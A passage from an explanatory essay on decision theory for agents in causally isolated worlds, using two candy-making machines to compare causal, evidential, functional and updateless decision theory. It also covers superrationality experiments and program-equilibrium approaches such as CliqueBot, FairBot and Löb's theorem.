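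This makes the candy example harder than ordinary promise-keeping. Suppose a buyer promises to pay for some furniture after it arrives. The buyer has a good causal reason to make the promise, since the seller won't deliver without it. But once the furniture arrives, the buyer would gain by not paying. A contract solves this problem, and the buyer should welcome one because it persuades the seller to deliver. Blue has no causal reason to make a promise in the first place, and a contract can't help because Red would never see it.

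Isolation also removes a possible defence of CDT. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that Eve's bad result doesn't count against standard decision theory, because it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle and rejects it. Even if the principle is right, it doesn't excuse the candy machines' result, because Blue can have a perfect lock and still decline to use it. If Red reasons the same way, both end up with 100, and a causal theorist has to defend that as the best either machine could do.

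### If Blue might be a simulation

Blue can reach the opposite conclusion by causal reasoning alone if Red predicts Blue by simulating it and then copies the simulation's choice. The simulated Blue has the same thoughts and information as the real one, so it can't tell which of the two it is. A machine that finds itself making Blue's decision might therefore assign a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation.

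If it is the real Blue, trading costs 100 blue candies, as before. If it is the simulation, its choice causes Red's. By trading, it brings about 300 blue candies in Red's world that wouldn't otherwise exist. The expected gain from trading is therefore:

½ × 300 − ½ × 100 = 100

Blue doesn't need to predict its other version's choice, because that choice adds the same amount whether this version trades or keeps. Trading is worthwhile if Blue assigns a probability above 1/4 to being the simulation. Cooper and colleagues make the same calculation for Newcomb's problem, where an even chance of being the predictor's simulation makes taking one box better by $499,500.

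The argument requires the simulated Blue to care about candies in the real worlds. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, which makes this argument about Newcomb's problem, assumes that a simulated agent would try to benefit its real counterpart, and says that the theory may fail here. The assumption is easier to accept for Blue than for most agents, because Blue's goal concerns only the number of candies, not Blue itself. But a simulated prisoner who cares only about his own sentence has no causal reason to stay silent, because helping the real prisoner does nothing for him.

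Blue also needs a reason for the probability it uses. If Red works out Blue's choice from general principles, without running anything like a copy of Blue, it is less clear that Blue could *be* part of the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that Blue should perhaps still consider this possible, on the view that an agent should identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does.

Even when the simulations are real, people can disagree about the right probability. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that simulates the agent only half the time, and Red could do the same. It tosses a fair coin, then simulates Blue and copies the simulation's choice on tails, or chooses at random on heads. One method gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2 and splits the tails half equally between the real Blue and the simulated one. Blue then has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation,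 which is the break-even point. Another method counts the Blues that make a decision. There are two on tails and one on heads, so the chance is 1/3, and trading gains about 33 candies. Philosophers have long debated which method is right using the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking.

This approach cannot always rescue CDT. Cooper and colleagues consider how another agent's behaviour varies with the probability with which the first agent chooses each of its options. If the behaviour varies smoothly, they can always find beliefs about being a simulation, or something like one, that let a causal reasoner endorse the policy that would have looked best in advance. But they prove that if the behaviour can jump suddenly, in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind will work.

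The example also assumes that Red copies the simulated Blue's choice, and a Red that followed CDT would need a reason to do that. Once it had seen the simulated Blue trade, it could get 400 red candies by keeping and only 300 by trading. It might copy if it suspected that it was a simulation run by Blue, but then each machine would have to simulate the other.

This isn't strictly a trade between isolated worlds, because no single Blue causally controls both its own world's candy and Red's. A simulated Blue runs on a computer in Red's world and affects Red by ordinary causes, while the real Blue can't affect Red at all. Theories that favour trading without any uncertainty about whether Blue is simulated need an account of how a single choice can count in both worlds.

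## How can a choice in one world bear on a choice in the other?

If Blue and Red run the same program, it does the same thing in both worlds. Neither machine affects the other, but Blue can't trade while Red doesn't. People who argue for trading usually start from this case and then ask how similar the machines must be for the argument to still work.

### Exact copies

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, describes a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, puts the copy far away, and shows both programs the same simulated room. Each program can take $1,000 for itself or send the other $1 million. Each wants money only for itself.

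Taking the $1,000 dominates, just as keeping does for Blue. But the programs start in the same state and receive the same inputs, so they will do the same thing unless a computer breaks down. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Carlsmith imagines offering the program $10 million to make the whiteboards differ. The program would fail, because its copy would think of the same tricks. Each program can therefore end up with $1 million or $1,000, and Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to choose the $1,000.

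A perfect copy of Blue would also want blue candies, so the two would have nothing to trade. Suppose instead that a designer writes one program that refers only to "my colour" and "the other colour", and installs it in both worlds. In each world, the program reads the same payoff table and decides whether to keep or trade. Only the last step, opening a tank of dye, depends on which colour is which. The totals of 400 and 0 can no longer occur, because they require the machines to act differently. Each machine gets 300 if the program trades and 100 if it keeps.

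Being copies isn't enough to make the machines trade. It rules out the outcomes in which one machine keeps and the other doesn't, but the program still has to choose between the remaining two. If it reasons by dominance, both machines keep and get 100 each.

Carlsmith argues that the program still has a choice to make, even though its code and inputs already settle what it will do. He points out that the same is true of every choice in a deterministic world, including the choice to make a sandwich. People in such a world still have to decide, and they sensibly do so by asking what will be true if they act one way or another. Blue's decision doesn't switch anything in Red's world from one state to another, but Carlsmith still speaks of a kind of "control" over the copy, which he finds deeply strange. In a comment on the essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of the agent as the algorithm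 that runs in both worlds, instead of as one copy that steers the other. A single decision then has results in both worlds, which is easier to accept.

### From copies to a shared way of reasoning

Carlsmith then considers imperfect copies. The copying process might introduce small errors, or one program might have a blue hat and the other a red one. Their whiteboards would soon differ, if only because one of them wrote about its hat. Their choices about the money could still match almost every time, because the hats have little to do with that decision. The copying might even change one program's values, so that one wants flourishing utopias and the other wants paperclips. Each would then know which of the two it is, as Blue and Red do, but their choices could still be correlated.

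Some small differences are more likely to make the two programs choose differently. Suppose one program can see a light that turns on once its copy has chosen. People who see such a light often start to reason that the other choice has already been made, so they may as well take the money. If Blue had a light like this and Red didn't, the two might choose differently even though they began as copies. The number of differences matters less than whether any of them affects the reasoning about this choice.

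Carlsmith uses a thought experiment from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) to test how strong a match has to be. In it, you can practise Newcomb's problem with play money as often as you like. You feint towards one box and lunge for both, or let the number of letters in a random sentence decide, and the predictor is right every time. After enough rounds, you would come to treat taking one box and finding the million as parts of one option. Drescher's version of the argument for cooperating also rests on the idea that a choice can be a means to an end it doesn't cause, as long as the end reliably goes with the choice.

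Machines that are only similar would fail this test, because their whims would soon diverge. Carlsmith grants that the case for cooperating feels weaker in that case, but holds that it is enough for the machines to match in the real decision, under the real incentives. Blue couldn't run the practice rounds anyway, because it would never see Red's results.

The weakest similarity that anyone has proposed is the ability to reason. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) points out that two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reason determines what to do in a prisoner's dilemma, all perfect reasoners who face the same dilemma will reach the same answer. So each only has to ask whether it would be better off if everyone cooperated or if everyone refused. Hofstadter calls players *superrational* if they reason this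 way and count on one another to do so. If Blue and Red are superrational, they will trade even if their hardware, programs and histories differ.

Superrational players might also consider rolling dice to decide whether to trade. If both machines trade with the same probability *x*, and their rolls are independent, Blue's expected total is 300*x*² + 400*x*(1 − *x*) + 100(1 − *x*)², which simplifies to 100 + 200*x*. This total rises with *x*, so both machines should trade for certain. Hofstadter reaches the same conclusion for a dilemma with different payoffs.

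A 2006 post to the extropy-chat mailing list, *Superrationality*, objects that rational players never had the option of cooperating, because cooperation is dominated. If so, the comparison between 300 and 100 would include a case that can't arise. The objection assumes that dominance settles what is rational, which Hofstadter disputes. But the post does find a gap in his argument, because the premise that all rational players act alike doesn't show which way they act. Two machines that both keep also act alike. Hofstadter needs a reason why a single player may compare the outcomes where both act alike and choose the better one. Evidential, functional and updateless decision theory each supply a different reason.

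### Blue's choice as evidence about Red's

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on the act. Let *p* be the probability that Red trades given that Blue trades, and *q* the probability that Red trades given that Blue keeps. The calculation is the same as for causal decision theory (CDT), except that *p* and *q* replace the single probability *r*. Trading is therefore worth 300*p* and keeping is worth 100 + 300*q*.

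If Blue and Red are twins, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so trading is worth 300 and keeping is worth 100. If Red is only similar to Blue, *p* might be 0.9 and *q* 0.1, which makes trading worth 270 and keeping worth 130. Trading is worth more whenever *p* − *q* is greater than 1/3.

Carlsmith defends this rule by arguing that its figures are the ones the agent should expect. A CDT agent that is 99 percent sure its twin will take the $1,000 values sending the million at only $10,000, even though it knows it will receive the full million if it sends the money.

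Lewis objected that EDT amounts to managing the news, or choosing acts for what they would indicate while ignoring what they would bring about. Carlsmith replies that news is surprisingly hard to manage. If you are 70 percent sure that your candidate lost yesterday's election, you will still be 70 percent sure if you leave the newspaper unread or write a different headline on the front page. Under EDT, an act counts in its own favour only if a well-informed agent would expect better outcomes on learning of it.

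### One procedure in two worlds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. A machine that follows FDT treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper*, this function answers the question "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

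Blue supposes that its decision procedure outputs "trade" and works out what else would be true. If Red runs the same procedure, Red trades too. If Red has a different design but predicts Blue by modelling Blue's procedure, the model also outputs "trade", and Red responds to that prediction. Anything about Red that doesn't depend on the procedure stays the same.

Suppose that Blue gives a probability of 0.8 to Red running the same procedure, and 0.2 to Red being an unrelated machine that is as likely to trade as to keep. The expected totals are:

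- Trading: 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 150 = 270
- Keeping: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130

EDT gives the same totals, because *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1 in this case. The theories agree as long as Blue's choice is evidence about Red's only because the two share a procedure.

### A common cause

Now suppose that the two worlds branched from a shared past, in which a fault may have entered the metal that both machines are built from. The machines run unrelated programs, and neither models the other. The fault is present with probability 1/2. If present, it jams the switch that each machine uses to carry out its decision, leaving it on "trade" with probability 0.9 and on "keep" otherwise. Without the fault, each machine trades with probability 0.1.

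If Blue trades, the fault is probably present, and Red has probably traded too. The probability that Red trades is *p* = 0.82 if Blue trades and *q* = 0.18 if Blue keeps. Under EDT, trading is therefore worth 246 and keeping is worth 154, so Blue should trade. Under FDT, Blue's procedure doesn't affect whether the metal is faulty, and Red trades with probability 1/2 whatever the procedure outputs. Trading is then worth 150 and keeping is worth 250, so Blue should try to keep.

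Most people side with FDT here, and philosophers have long used similar cases against EDT. In the best-known case, a lesion causes both a fatal illness and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself does no harm. Giving up smoking to avoid evidence of the lesion seems silly.

Defenders of EDT reply that an agent can usually detect the cause before it acts. If Blue inspects its switch and finds the fault, it knows that Red will trade with probability 0.9 whatever Blue does. Keeping is then worth 370 and trading 270. If Blue finds no fault, keeping is worth 130 and trading 30. EDT recommends keeping in both cases. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, because a smoker who notices the craving, or "tickle", learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting up. The defence works only for agents that can observe everything that influences their decisions. Carlsmith doubts that EDT always gets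 the right answer for agents that can't.

The case is also a problem for FDT. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a physical process that inclines people to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also puts money in the opaque box. If the process fills the box directly, FDT treats the link as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If an agent inspects the process, predicts the choice from it and then fills the box, FDT presumably recommends taking only one. MacAskill then simplifies this agent step by step until it does little more than pass on the process's effect. At some point FDT's recommendation must switch, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

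Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, replied to MacAskill that every decision theory has points where a small change reverses its recommendation. CDT's recommendation, for example, reverses when a small shift in probability moves one option's expected value just above another's. This is a fair answer to the charge of discontinuity, but it doesn't explain why a prediction should count when an equally strong correlation doesn't.

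### Changing course at the last minute

Suppose Blue has resolved to trade but can still change its mind, and it predicts that Red will trade too. It then notices that if Red trades, keeping would give it 400 candies instead of 300.

Reversing benefits Blue only if Red fails to foresee it. If Red is Blue's twin, it notices the same opportunity at the same point in its reasoning, so both reverse and end up with 100 candies. If Red is some other kind of accurate predictor, it predicts Blue's final act, including any second thoughts. Blue expected Red to trade only because Blue expected to trade itself, so if Blue reverses, it no longer has reason to expect 300 candies from Red.

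Hofstadter considers a player who has the other players' answers on the table in sealed envelopes, which makes the temptation much stronger. Suppose the envelopes hold answers to the division problem, and you check your working and correct your own answer from 49 to 39. You revise your opinion of what the other answers have been all along, but you don't imagine that they have just changed. A player who is persuaded at the last moment to refuse should likewise conclude that the same argument had already persuaded the others.

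The calculation changes if Blue has established what Red does without assuming anything about its own choice, for example by running Red's whole program. If the result was "trade", Blue is certain that Red trades whatever Blue does. Both *p* and *q* are then 1, so under EDT keeping is worth 400 and trading 300. If the result was "keep", keeping is worth 100 and trading nothing. An evidential reasoner that has worked out Red's choice will therefore keep in either case, for the same reason as a causal one. An accurate Red can foresee this, so it has nothing to gain by trading. Blue ends up with 100, and would have done better if it had not worked out Red's choice first.

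Exact twins can't learn each other's decisions before making their own. If Blue did, it would have information that its twin lacked, and the two would no longer have the same inputs.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the rule that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned any particular facts. A policy assigns an action to each thing the agent might learn. If Blue and its twin learn nothing, the only policies to compare are trading, which yields 300, and keeping, which yields 100.

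The theory's advice is distinctive when Blue does learn what Red has chosen. Suppose Red knows how Blue would respond to each of Red's choices and picks the one that leads to more red candies. Blue has four possible policies.

| Blue's policy | Red's total if it trades | Red's total if it keeps | Red's choice | Blue's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trade | 300 | 400 | Keep | 0 |
| Do what Red does | 300 | 100 | Trade | 300 |
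| Do the opposite of Red | 0 | 400 | Keep | 0 |
| Always keep | 0 | 100 | Keep | 100 |

Blue's best policy is to do what Red does. If an updateless Blue finds that Red has traded, it trades too, even though keeping would make 100 more blue candies. It doesn't compare 300 with 400 at that point, because Red would have kept if Blue were a machine that would take the 400. Always trading does worse for Blue than always keeping, because it gives Red no reason to trade. The table assumes that Red treats Blue's response as depending on Red's choice, which a Red that followed CDT would not do. It also assumes that Red chooses without waiting to learn what Blue has done, because two machines that both waited would never finish.

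Yudkowsky and Soares want FDT to give the same kind of advice when an agent can already see what the other has done. Demski describes FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories, with UDT as a more concrete member. Whether an agent sets aside what it has learned is also a separate question from which links it counts. In the faulty-metal case, for example, a machine that evaluated its policy evidentially would still trade, while one that considered only what depended on its procedure would not.

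An updateless agent still uses what it learns. MacAskill objects that an updateless person who used to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since discovered they prefer hummus, would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski replies that the best policy to choose in advance is to eat whichever you turn out to like. UDT differs from ordinary reasoning only when someone's response to the agent's policy affects what the agent is likely to find.

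Choosing a policy in advance easily handles the case that Carlsmith considers most damaging to EDT. A reliable predictor checks your house for termites, which would cost you $1 million. She sends you a letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will pay her $1,000 on reading the letter. Once the letter has arrived, paying is strong evidence that you have no termites, so under EDT, you should pay. But a policy of paying doesn't prevent termites and mainly brings more letters, so anyone choosing a policy beforehand would choose not to pay.

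Carlsmith is less sure how far back an agent should go to choose its policy, and knows of no principled place to stop. Blue needs to choose from a moment when it knew how Red responds to predictions but not what Red had chosen, and there may never have been such a moment. If it goes back further, to before it knew its own yields, it has to weigh worlds in which trading is a bad idea. People who did the same might be bound by what they believed as children.

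### What people do

In 1983, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and offered them money from *Scientific American*. Each had to answer "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect, and the answer counted as that person's move against each of the nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told them that they were all about equally bright and asked them not to consult anyone.

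Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision, but concluded that nothing he did would affect the others and defected. Scott Buresh came close to the superrational argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and guessed from this that about a third of the players would. He then treated that number as fixed and defected. Hofstadter thought those who cooperated did so for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Dan Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international magazine to report that he had defected, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

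The result is poor evidence against superrationality, which concerns players who count on one another to reason perfectly. Hofstadter later wished that the letter had stressed this. But the result does show that bright people facing the same problem don't necessarily make the same choice. These players weren't twins, and their choices weren't linked. A cooperator who had switched to defecting while the others kept their choices would have received $39 instead of $15.

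A better-known experiment compares what people do when they know the other player's move with what they do when they don't. In Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, facing each opponent only once. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, the experimenters told participants that they had been randomly selected for a "bonus group" and could therefore learn an opponent's move before choosing. *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games* (Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants cooperated 3 percent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16 percent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 percent when they didn't know.

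If learning the other player's move only told people which situation they were in, the cooperation rate when the move was unknown would lie between 3 and 16 percent. The actual pattern looks like a weak form of evidential reasoning. An evidential reasoner facing someone similar would cooperate while the other's move was unknown and defect once it was known. Shafir and Tversky discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the other's even though they don't really believe it. Daley and Sadowski formalize a similar idea in *Foundations for Cooperation in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, using a model where each player's expectations about the opponent change with the player's own choice.

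The same results can be explained without any such link. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir suggest that people facing an unknown event are often reluctant to think through what they would do in each case. Nobandegani and colleagues reproduce the pattern with simulated players who are purely selfish and estimate the value of each option from a single imagined outcome. These players treat the opponent's move as an independent coin toss, yet still cooperate more when that move is unknown.

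Payoffs also affect how often people cooperate. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma once and varied only the reward for mutual cooperation. The cooperation rate rose from 23 to 60 percent as the reward grew. Evidential reasoners would respond this way, but so would people who like to return a kindness they expect.

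These experiments give evidence about how closely one person's choice tracks another's, and among ordinary people the link seems to be loose. They can't settle what an ideal reasoner should do, just as a survey of common arithmetic mistakes can't settle the right answer to a sum.

### Objections to functional decision theory

After refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal, Schwarz wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), in which he calls FDT's advice in several cases insane. He argues that someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once, should obviously pay. Under FDT, they should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz answers that this person has already received a threat and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other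 accepts.

MacAskill strengthens the objection with a case in which you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. According to FDT, you should take the left-hand box, even though you will burn to death. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the option with the highest payoff when you know for certain what each option will bring.

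Demski defends the advice as a good bet. People disposed to take the right-hand box almost always lose $100, while people disposed to take the left-hand box almost always find it empty and lose nothing. To Demski, complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a bet at excellent odds because you happened to lose it. This is a strong argument for having the disposition, but MacAskill can accept it and still ask why someone who can see the bomb should act on a disposition that is about to kill them.

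The bomb case has limited bearing on the candy machines. In the basic example, Blue doesn't know what Red will do, so trading doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs. The principle applies only if Blue has already worked out that Red trades, since trading then means giving up a certain 400 for a certain 300.

A more technical objection does apply to the basic example. If Blue's procedure in fact outputs "keep", then asking what would happen if it output "trade" means supposing something mathematically false. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that Red's world contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for making such suppositions. Demski agrees that the problem is serious but thinks every theory will eventually face it. CDT also takes its causal structure as given, and any agent that can calculate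 its own decision has to reason about the decisions it won't make.

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it wherever an ordinary one does. It might be computing different answers, or the same answers in a different notation. The same puzzle arises for Blue and Red, because when both trade, one produces red candy and the other blue. Their outputs are opposite if we describe them by colour, but match if we describe them as "mine" and "the other's".

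For twins, the choice of description doesn't matter. Blue makes red candy if and only if Red makes blue candy, whatever anyone calls the outputs, and that is enough for Blue to compare 300 with 100. The doubt is more serious for machines with different designs, because someone has to decide which parts of Red count as running Blue's procedure and which merely resemble it.

Defenders often say that agents who follow FDT do better. Schwarz replies, much as Lewis did about Newcomb's problem, that they do better only because they tend to face better options. Even counting that advantage, he can construct cases where they do worse. In one, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so FDT tells him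 to have children. Followers of CDT in his position would not have children and would avoid the misery. A defender might answer that his father's choice also gave him a life that he values, but he can't lose that life now by deciding differently.

Both critics think they can secure cooperation without a new theory. Schwarz would build agents that follow CDT and care about others. If Blue counted each red candy as half a blue one, making 300 red candies would be worth 150 to it, while keeping would be worth 100, so it would trade even if Red was sure to keep. This works, but Blue would be acting out of kindness rather than making an exchange, and a Blue that cared only about blue candies would still get only 100.

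MacAskill, like the causal theorists who separate an act from the disposition behind it, would apply CDT to characters as well as to acts. On this view, the right kind of person to be may be one who cooperates, if the dilemmas recur or if other people can tell what kind of person you are. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) says that decision theory is about decisions, not dispositions, and one reader complains that this wins the argument by definition. MacAskill's broader view makes no difference for the candy machines, because Red can't detect Blue's character, just as it couldn't detect a lock that forced Blue to trade.

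## How can each machine predict the other without a message?

Blue can't see into Red's world, so it has to predict what Red will do from what it knows about the kind of machine Red is. Red has to do the same for Blue. But each machine's choice may depend on the other's, so neither prediction seems able to come first. Researchers who study programs that read each other's code have found two ways around this problem, and each fits into a few lines of instructions.

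### Why the offer needs a condition

Blue can't simply trade whatever Red does, because a Red that foresaw this would keep and leave Blue with nothing.

An agent that accepts functional or updateless decision theory trades only when trading gets it more of what it wants, not out of friendliness towards other such agents. Trading does that for Blue only if Red's choice depends on Blue's. If Red will trade whatever Blue does, a Blue that wants blue candies should keep and take the 400.

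Blue's decision has to depend on whether this particular Red would trade, so a good chance that Red will trade is not enough. Suppose Blue can't examine Red closely, but knows that nine in ten machines of Red's make would trade, and decides to trade on that basis. Blue would then treat every machine of that make alike, including the one in ten that wouldn't trade. Any of them could switch to keeping and still get 300 candies from Blue, so a Red that understood Blue's reasoning would keep.

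Blue therefore needs a *conditional policy*: trade if the other machine would trade with a machine that follows this policy, and otherwise keep. If Red predicts this policy, it can no longer get 400 by keeping.

In the simplest version, Blue compares the text of Red's program with its own, trades if the two are identical, and otherwise keeps. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described such a program, now called CliqueBot, in the 1980s, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) recount in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz used the same idea to introduce *program equilibrium*. Two players each submit a program that can read the other's, and the pair is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Two CliqueBots get 300 candies each, and a player who submitted anything else would get at most 100, because the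 remaining CliqueBot would keep.

CliqueBot is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two CliqueBots will defect if one has an extra comment in its code. The candy machines would also defect if Blue's program contained the word "blue" where Red's contained "red". To cooperate, their designers, working in separate worlds, would have to write the same program character for character. A more robust program for Blue would respond to what Red does, regardless of how Red's code is written.

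### Running the other machine's program

If each machine tries to predict the other by running its program, neither ever gets an answer. Blue runs Red's program with Blue's own program as the partner, but the simulated Red starts by simulating Blue, which starts by simulating Red, and so on without end.

A limit on the number of levels doesn't help if the machines keep when they reach it. Suppose each stops predicting after twenty levels. The innermost machine keeps, the one above it makes the same choice, and so on up to the two real machines, which also keep.

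Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, makes the chain stop at random, with a trade at the end of it. Blue's program would be:

1. With a probability of 5 percent, trade without looking at Red.
2. Otherwise, run Red's program with this program as its partner, and do whatever it does.

Suppose Red runs the same program. Each level has a 5 percent chance of being the last, so the chain averages 20 levels, counting Blue's own run. It goes past 100 levels only about once in 170 runs. The last level always trades, and each level above copies the one below it, up to Blue. Both machines therefore trade every time, although each has only a 5 percent chance of trading without checking what the other does.

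Against a Red that always keeps, Blue trades 5 percent of the time and gets nothing. The rest of the time it copies Red by keeping, and gets 100. It averages 95 candies, 5 fewer than it would without the random step. Red averages 115, because one time in twenty Blue makes 300 red candies for it. Red would still do much better by trading, which would bring it 300.

Red can't gain by trading only some of the time either. For each percentage point Red takes off its chance of trading, it gains an average of 1 red candy in its own world but loses 2.85 that Blue would have made.

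*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, which are the candy totals divided by 100. With those payoffs, two such programs are in equilibrium if the chance of trading outright is above zero and at most two thirds. At two thirds, a Red that always kept would average 300 candies, as many as it would get by trading. With a smaller chance, Blue loses less on average against a Red that keeps, but the chain is longer, averaging 100 levels at a chance of 1 percent.

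Oesterheld compares the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for players who meet many times. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Blue and Red choose only once, but the levels of simulation act like earlier rounds, so each machine can respond to the other's simulated choice even though it will never see the real one.

If Blue must simulate both Red and a third machine, Green, and each of those must simulate two others, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average and the total grows without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Each program first draws a random number to decide which imaginary round it is in. It then gives the programs it simulates random numbers that place them in earlier rounds, so the simulations must eventually stop. The method works best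 when all the programs can see the same random numbers, which isolated machines can't. But Cooper and colleagues show that three-way cooperation is still possible with separate random numbers if the players' utilities are additively separable, as plain candy counts are.

### Proving that the other machine trades

The other approach replaces simulation with logic. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. For Blue, it would be:

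1. Search for a proof that Red's program trades when this program is its partner.
2. If there is one, trade. Otherwise, keep.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms can describe computer programs because logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never trades with a machine that keeps, so it gets the full 100 candies against a Red that always keeps. The simulating machine averages 95 against the same Red.

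When FairBot meets FairBot, both machines trade. Critch reports that he got this wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked. Each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so it is tempting to conclude that both searches fail and both machines keep.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that, for any given statement *S*, the axioms prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true". By *Löb's theorem*, they also prove *S*.

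Surprisingly, if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove for every statement that a proof of it would make it true. For example, it can't prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5", because by Löb's theorem it could then also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that applying the theorem to a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

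For two FairBots, let *S* be the statement "Blue and Red both trade". If *S* has a proof, then there is a proof that Red trades, and Blue's search will find it, so Blue will trade. Red will trade for the same reason. So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true. This implication follows from the two programs and can be proved in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, *S* therefore has a proof. Each machine finds a proof that the other trades, so both trade.

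The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians know how to build in arithmetic. For the two machines, that sentence, *L*, is "if *L* has a proof, then both machines trade".

1. Suppose *L* has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so arithmetic can also prove that *L* has one.
2. Combining that fact with *L* gives a proof that both machines trade.
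3. If there is a proof that both machines trade, they do trade, because of how their programs work.
4. So if *L* has a proof, both machines trade. But that is exactly what *L* claims, so this reasoning is a proof of *L*.
5. Since *L* has a proof, step 2 gives a proof that both machines trade.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues work through it for two versions of FairBot, which can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms are strong enough to support the argument.

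Once Blue has proved that Red trades, Blue could get 400 candies by keeping instead of trading. But FairBot has no step that would let Blue keep after finding this proof. If it had one, Red couldn't have proved that Blue trades, and Blue wouldn't have found its proof about Red either.

The same reasoning doesn't show that both machines keep. FairBot keeps when its search fails, so a proof that Red keeps would have to show that no proof of Blue's trading exists. Any proof in arithmetic that a statement has no proof would also prove that arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything.

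*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that reverses FairBot's rule and cooperates unless it can prove that its partner defects. This sounds more generous than FairBot, but if both candy machines used it and could search far enough for proofs, both would keep. Each machine keeps if it finds a proof that the other does, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

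Critch and colleagues left open what happens when this trusting program meets FairBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answer the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other. In their proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length, so the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects, so it must defect while the trusting program cooperates. In the candy example, FairBot gets 400 and the trusting machine gets nothing.

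### Refusing to repay unconditional givers

FairBot can easily prove that a Red that always trades will trade, so it trades too. Both get 300, but Blue could have had 400 by not trading. Barasz and colleagues think trading here can look like simple decency because we picture the partner as a person. They describe someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and make this person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. The situation has the form of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner that always cooperates, but nobody thinks the person owes it to the virus to spread it.

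PrudentBot therefore adds a second test. A Blue running PrudentBot would trade only if it could prove both that Red trades with it and that Red would keep against a machine that always keeps. A Red that trades with everyone fails the second test, so Blue keeps and gets 400. A Red running FairBot or PrudentBot passes both tests.

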